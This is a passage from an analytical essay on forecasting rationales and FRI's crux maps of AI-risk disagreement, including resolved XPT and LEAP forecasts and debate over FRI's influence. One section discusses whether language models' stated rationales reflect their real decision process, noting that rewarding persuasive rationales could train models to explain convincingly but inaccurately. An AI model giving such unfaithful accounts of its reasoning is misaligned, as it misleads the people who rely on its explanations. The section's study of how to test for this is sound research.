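A worldview can still be a reason, and a forecaster can state it. "The world usually changes slowly" is a claim about history, and people can argue about which changes to count. Researchers could collect old predictions based on multi-step arguments and check how many came true. FRI has proposed studying whether trust in multi-step arguments correlates with forecasting accuracy. Deferring to others can also be reasonable. A forecaster who writes "I say 10% because three people who know more than I do say 10%" is being honest, and readers learn whose change of mind would matter. But forecasters rarely write these reasons down, perhaps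 because they sound less impressive than an argument about AI, and this makes the reasons hard for analysts to find.

### Rationales that language models write

When a person chooses a forecast and asks a language model to explain it, the model has no access to that person's thinking beyond what they type. It can only supply arguments that usually accompany such a number, so it is in much the same position as the people who guessed how details in a job application would affect a reader. Even a good explanation of why someone might say 12% is therefore almost no evidence of why this person did.

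By contrast, a model that explains its own forecast is describing a process that took place inside it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) used policy capturing to test how much of such a process a model can report. The researchers invented 100 characters, each choosing between two options, such as two flats, and gave each character random weights for five features. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on examples of the characters' choices without showing them the weights. The models then made new choices, from which the researchers inferred the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each feature.

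Reported and inferred weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 for versions without the training, so common sense about what people want in a flat can't explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. This second round of training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled.

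The models evidently had some usable information about their own decisions, but a correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. The task was much simpler than forecasting, since the models reported five numbers instead of writing an argument. The models improved through training on accurate reports. Prizes and user ratings may instead reward rationales that people find convincing, which could teach a model to write persuasively without making its explanations more accurate.

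Researchers can test a model much more thoroughly than a person. They can run the same question hundreds of times with and without another forecaster's number in the prompt, and see whether the model's forecasts move towards that number. If they do, but the rationales discuss only economics and technology, the rationales have left out something that influenced the forecasts. Researchers can also remove a fact that the rationales emphasise from the prompt. If the forecasts stay the same, that fact probably had no influence on them, unless the model already knew it or had other evidence for the same point.

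Some forecasting systems combine several runs into one forecast. A rationale from a single run can't fully explain the combined forecast, however accurately it describes that run. An analyst would need the rationales and forecasts from all the runs, which Reber and colleagues' definition of a crux also requires.

### Separating operative reasons from decorative ones

The most direct way to test whether a stated reason drives a person's forecast is to change their confidence in that reason and ask for the forecast again. Suppose many economists forecast only 2.5% growth and cite slow AI adoption as the reason. Researchers could show a random half of them new, real evidence that companies are adopting AI quickly, and show the rest something unrelated. They should then ask everyone how likely slow adoption is, as well as how much growth they expect. If people become much less confident that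 adoption will be slow but still forecast 2.5% growth, slow adoption was probably not holding their forecast down. If they don't believe the new evidence, researchers can't tell from the test whether slow adoption drives the forecast.

The experiment should include economists who never mentioned adoption. If the evidence raises their forecasts just as much, a tag for slow adoption doesn't identify the people who rely on that reason. Researchers may also need to challenge several reasons together, because a forecaster with many independent reasons may not change the forecast when one fails, even if losing all of them would change it completely.

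It would also help to record forecasters' reasons before they have a number to defend. Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004), in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, asked 20 doctors to think aloud as they received information about each patient, before deciding on treatment. Some doctors counted a patient's smoking in favour of the drug, and others counted it against. Forecasters could think aloud in the same way while reading the background to a question, though they might start arguing for a conclusion before they announce it.

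Preregistration makes forecasters commit to their reasons in advance. A forecaster might record that they will move from 20% to 28% if METR finds dangerous abilities. If METR finds them and the forecaster moves only to 21%, they have made about 14% of the predicted change, measured in log odds. They may have a good explanation, such as reassuring news from the same month, so researchers should ask for a new forecast soon after each event and compare many forecasters and events. The conditional forecasts that FRI collected in 2023 can serve as such commitments.

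A panel such as LEAP can follow the same people for years, which makes it possible to check their stated reasons against their later forecasts without an experiment. Suppose a forecaster justifies a low probability by saying that AI can't do a certain kind of mathematics, and AI then does it. If they raise their forecast, the reason probably influenced it. If they keep the same probability and cite robotics instead, mathematics may not have influenced the forecast, or robotics may have been an equally important reason that they hadn't mentioned. A forecaster who replaces one failed reason after another without changing the probability is probably basing it on something other than the stated reasons.

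## What crux maps have changed in practice

A crux map is a published list of the questions behind a disagreement, with some measure of how much each one matters. It could affect what people believe, what researchers study next, what funders pay for, or what companies and governments decide. To credit a map with any of these effects, we have to ask what would have happened without it, since a funder that cites a map, for example, may have decided before reading it.

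### Beliefs and later research

The 2023 project barely changed its participants' forecasts, but people can learn from a crux map without changing their forecasts. Some scientists quoted in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* kept both theories but learned when each one holds. One wrote that "each theory has evolved a bit".

A map can also correct an outsider's picture of the debate. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, FRI's research director tells the host, Luisa Rodriguez, that the two groups gave close forecasts of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. Rodriguez had often heard sceptics say that safety work or good governance would prevent a disaster. She now concluded that they mainly expect the danger to come later, and that both groups might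 therefore want many of the same precautions. The map almost certainly changed her mind, since she was reacting to its figures. But she may have read too much into them, because they cover outcomes much milder than extinction.

The effects on research are harder to separate from what FRI would have done anyway. Its work on conditional trees has similar aims to the 2023 project, but Rosenberg and colleagues say it was already under way when they published their results. They also invited readers to propose better cruxes. One reader suggested a way to define an AI takeover, and FRI's staff replied that such details would help them write later questions. That effect is small, but it probably required publishing the map.

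### The call for better AI benchmarks

The best-documented effect on funding involves a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The call sought better benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure what AI can do. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, says the XPT partly inspired the call and gives two reasons in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (Rosenberg, 2026). XPT participants expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks was not a crux in disagreements about AI's impact. A funder who wanted tests that might change people's minds would therefore need new ones. Rosenberg adds that the call cites the XPT, and that FRI heard the XPT played a role in the call's conception and launch.

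At the same time, the foundation issued a companion call for research on the real-world effects of large language models. This call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, names the XPT as an example of how to collect expert forecasts and thanks Karger for discussions. It especially asks for forecasts of AI's impacts and risks conditional on particular benchmark results, which is close to asking whether benchmarks are cruxes. But the foundation's stated reason for acting was that experts disagreed about what these systems would soon be able to do, and the call doesn't mention the finding about cruxes. The call shows that the foundation knew FRI's work and liked its methods, but not that a crux map changed the foundation's plans.

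The finding was also less secure than Rosenberg's summary suggests. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT often agreed about near-term AI, which would rule those questions out as cruxes, but they did not agree about every benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI achieved on four mathematics and language tests, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. When the groups differ that much, only conditional forecasts can show whether the benchmarks matter. The 2023 project collected such forecasts for other capability milestones and found that most of those milestones mattered little, so Rosenberg's conclusion is probably right.

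The foundation might have issued the call even without the XPT. Rosenberg claims only that the XPT "partially inspired" it. Ajeya Cotra drafted most of the companion call, with help from Isabel Juniewicz and Tom Davidson. In 2020, two years before the tournament, Cotra had published a long report on when transformative AI might arrive, and people with that background could easily have wanted better benchmarks already.

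One critic asked FRI to estimate how much each decision was worth and how much more likely FRI had made it. The companion call led to $2 million in grants. If the XPT raised the chance of such a call from 70% to 90%, it could be credited with a fifth of that money, or $400,000, but with none if the chance was already 90% without it. These probabilities are invented, but somebody at the foundation could supply better ones.

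Rosenberg is also an interested party. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute forecasting benchmark*, FRI received $100,000 through the benchmarks call to work with Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory on a test of how well language models forecast. The companion call paid for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects, which sounds like LEAP, though the foundation doesn't name the recipient. The foundation had also paid for the 2023 project. Rosenberg's account may still be true, but a statement from Cotra about what she would otherwise have done would be much stronger evidence.

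### Influence that stays confidential

Rosenberg was replying to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), in which a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued that donors in the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting. The critic put these donors' spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million, and wrote that malaria charities can count the lives they save, but nobody could point to a forecast that had led to a demonstrably better decision about something that matters.

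Rosenberg answered that FRI had informed AI companies' policies for managing risks as their models become more capable. He said it had also advised senior US national security officials and was in contact with the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British government's science and technology department. He added that the International AI Safety Report and RAND, an American research organisation, had cited its work. He said he could not share most of the details of FRI's influence on decisions.

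Several people thought this established little. One commenter on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* wrote that stating that forecasts had informed a policy was not enough, and that nobody had shown whether the influence was good or bad. Rosenberg agreed, and said FRI had shown its case studies to its funders and let them judge. Funders can see evidence that the public can't, but they also have some reason to believe that their own grants worked. The commenter offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the case studies.

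Another commenter thought AI companies would have behaved the same way without FRI. They also thought the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were absurdly low, and worried that FRI's advice had made the companies' policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the work was mostly about biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them, where superforecasters and experts tend to agree.

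That is a reasonable answer to the worry about extinction estimates, but it weakens the case for crux maps. If superforecasters and experts agree, there is no gap between them for a crux to explain. The companies presumably used forecasts of how large a risk is, or how much a safeguard would reduce it. Rosenberg says ForecastBench, FRI's test of AI forecasting, drew the interest from national security officials. Of the examples he gives, only the benchmarks call depends on a finding about cruxes. The method may have been more useful than the maps, though, since Rosenberg says decision-makers often find conditional forecasts about policies the most helpful kind.

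Citations have a similar weakness, since a government report can cite FRI for a median forecast without using anything FRI learned about why people disagree. Payment is somewhat better evidence, because companies don't usually pay for things they consider worthless. One commenter had the impression that AI companies pay FRI for forecasts to use in safety planning. But a company might also buy a forecast to support a decision it has already made.

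Before this exchange, a contributor to *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting* had already called the visible impact of two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and INFER, underwhelming for what they cost, and doubted that their private influence made up for it. A researcher involved in a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies suggested a more practical way to settle the dispute, which was to measure what share of an organisation's budget goes through teams that use forecasts and how much the forecasts change those teams' choices. She expected most organisations that show an interest in forecasts to do nothing substantive with them. She knew of no randomised trials, but was working on one.

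### Whether readers can use a published crux

Even someone who wants to act on a crux map may not know how. In 2024, shortly after FRI published the results of its adversarial collaboration, the co-founder of an AI forecasting company wrote that the project had explained its forecasts better than other recent projects had. He still couldn't use its cruxes to update his own models of the world.

The critic used "model" to mean an argument with facts and numbers that a reader can replace. One of his examples is Joe Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI risk, in which a reader can change the probability of any step. Readers can't do this with FRI's results, which show how far METR's finding would move the median concerned participant's forecast, but not which part of the participant's reasoning it would change. He found only two references to models like Carlsmith's in FRI's long report, and bet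 that the participants would have converged more if they had used such models.

FRI's method partly explains the problem. Rosenberg and colleagues did not collect detailed rationales for the flash forecasts, so readers have little besides the numbers for most of the questions. Nobody has tested whether using a model leads to convergence, and it may only move the disagreement into the model's inputs. For example, two people can accept all six of Carlsmith's steps and still give them very different probabilities.

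A reply from FRI's side pointed out that readers can enter their own probabilities in its VOI and VOD calculators. That lets them check whether a question is a crux for them, but only if they already know what they would conclude from the answer. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy defended forecasts without rationales, arguing that rationales take time to write and that numbers alone can show when opinion has shifted, or where people disagree and should be asked for their reasons. The grantmaker added that people use weather forecasts without knowing what went into them. The critic answered that senior decision-makers tend to glance at a forecaster's track record, nod, and ask how they are supposed to use the forecast.

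Another commenter noted that how to combine forecasts depends on the reasons behind them. Suppose three advisers each say something is 70% likely, and each would have said 50% without any evidence. If all three relied on the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. If they had independent evidence, it should rise to about 93%, because the odds multiply to (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the rationales to tell which answer is right.

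FRI's leaders accept much of this criticism. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a policymaker will find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a decision. Rosenberg thinks forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research reports, ideally written by several experts who disagree. He says such reports often don't exist.

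Other groups have tried different formats. By 2024, Metaculus and INFER were using AI to summarise forecasters' comments. That year, a Google DeepMind paper on testing its models for dangerous abilities included forecasts by outside forecasters. It listed a few cruxes, but the critic complained that it gave no complete arguments. Prediction markets are less promising because, as Rosenberg notes, traders have an incentive to keep their reasons to themselves.

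The critic preferred a format that the blogger Scott Alexander used in 2019, in which two people with opposite views write one summary of the evidence together. By the critic's count, four of eight pairs reached a shared conclusion, including one on the economic effects of automation by AI. The reader then gets the result of the debate without having to work through it. But a joint summary is easiest to write when the evidence already exists, and it seldom does for forecasts for 2100.

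### Which of the 2023 questions have resolved

Most of FRI's 2023 questions run until 2030, so the main test of whether forecasters change their forecasts as they said they would is still to come. As of December 2026, FRI does not appear to have resolved any of the questions publicly or published new forecasts from the 22 participants.

Some of the questions can't resolve early, including one about what superforecasters will believe in 2030 and one about average economic growth from 2023 to 2030. Others, such as the METR question, can resolve yes as soon as the event happens but no only at the deadline, so the early resolutions will mostly be yes. Since the concerned group gave higher probabilities to most of the events, it will tend to look more accurate in 2027 than it will once all the questions have resolved.

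One question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems. AI has since solved open problems, so the answer is probably yes, depending on the exact criteria. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did (20% against 10%), but it was never much of a crux. In Rosenberg and colleagues' data, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe is 0.12% if the answer is yes and 0.10% if it is no, and the concerned group's is 20% if yes and about 24% if no. Readers of the map could therefore have predicted that a mathematical breakthrough wouldn't settle the argument about extinction.

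A question about AI's forecasting skill also looks more likely to resolve yes than it did in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a trend that would have AI match the best human forecasters in about six months, and says that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating AI. The predicted effect is again small, since the median sceptic would be at 0.20% after a yes and 0.10% after a no.

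Questions that remain open should also have shifted people's forecasts a little. One was whether two major powers would officially declare war on each other, and remain at war for at least a year, by January 2030. The concerned group's median probability was 11.5%, and its median forecasts of catastrophe were 40% with such a war and 18.9% without one. Suppose one person held all three views, the risk of war was constant, and no such war had started by December 2026. A war would then have only about two years left to start and still last a year by the deadline, so the chance of a yes would be roughly 4%. That person's forecast of catastrophe should have fallen from 21.3% to 19.8% just because no such war had started.

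Such small changes will be difficult to detect. The concerned group's median moved more than this during the project, partly because of outside news. If METR reports dangerous abilities in 2028 and the group's forecasts rise by two points over the following year, nobody will know whether the finding caused the rise. Even if FRI asks for new forecasts straight after the report, 11 people per group may be too few to detect a change this small.

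### What other resolved forecasts show

The XPT has produced more results. On each of the four AI tests, superforecasters were further from what happened than experts were:

| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
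| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and much more carbon capture than the world had by 2024. Their error about AI was therefore not just a general tendency to expect slow change.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their forecasts of long-term risk, so the results don't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. One would expect this if benchmark progress is not a crux, though 38 questions, only some about AI, are a fairly weak test.

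Forecasts from the newer LEAP panel have had less time to be tested. In spring 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Less than three weeks later, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, covering about 84% of the increase the median expert had expected by December.

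LEAP's panellists have also changed their views of AI's long-term effects, though not dramatically. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of repeat participants stayed within one level of their 2025 forecast on the ten-level scale of AI's impact on society by 2040, while 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Superforecasters raised their forecasts more than experts did, which narrowed the gap between the two groups' averages from 0.36 levels to 0.17.

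About half of the LEAP gap closed in nine months without an adversarial collaboration, whereas the best question from the 2023 project should close about 5% of the median pair's gap by 2030. The comparison is rough, because the LEAP gap started small and concerns AI's general impact, not extinction. The superforecasters may have been responding to new AI systems, to each other or to the general change in opinion. FRI could have narrowed down the explanation by asking them in 2025 which events would raise their forecasts, and by how much.
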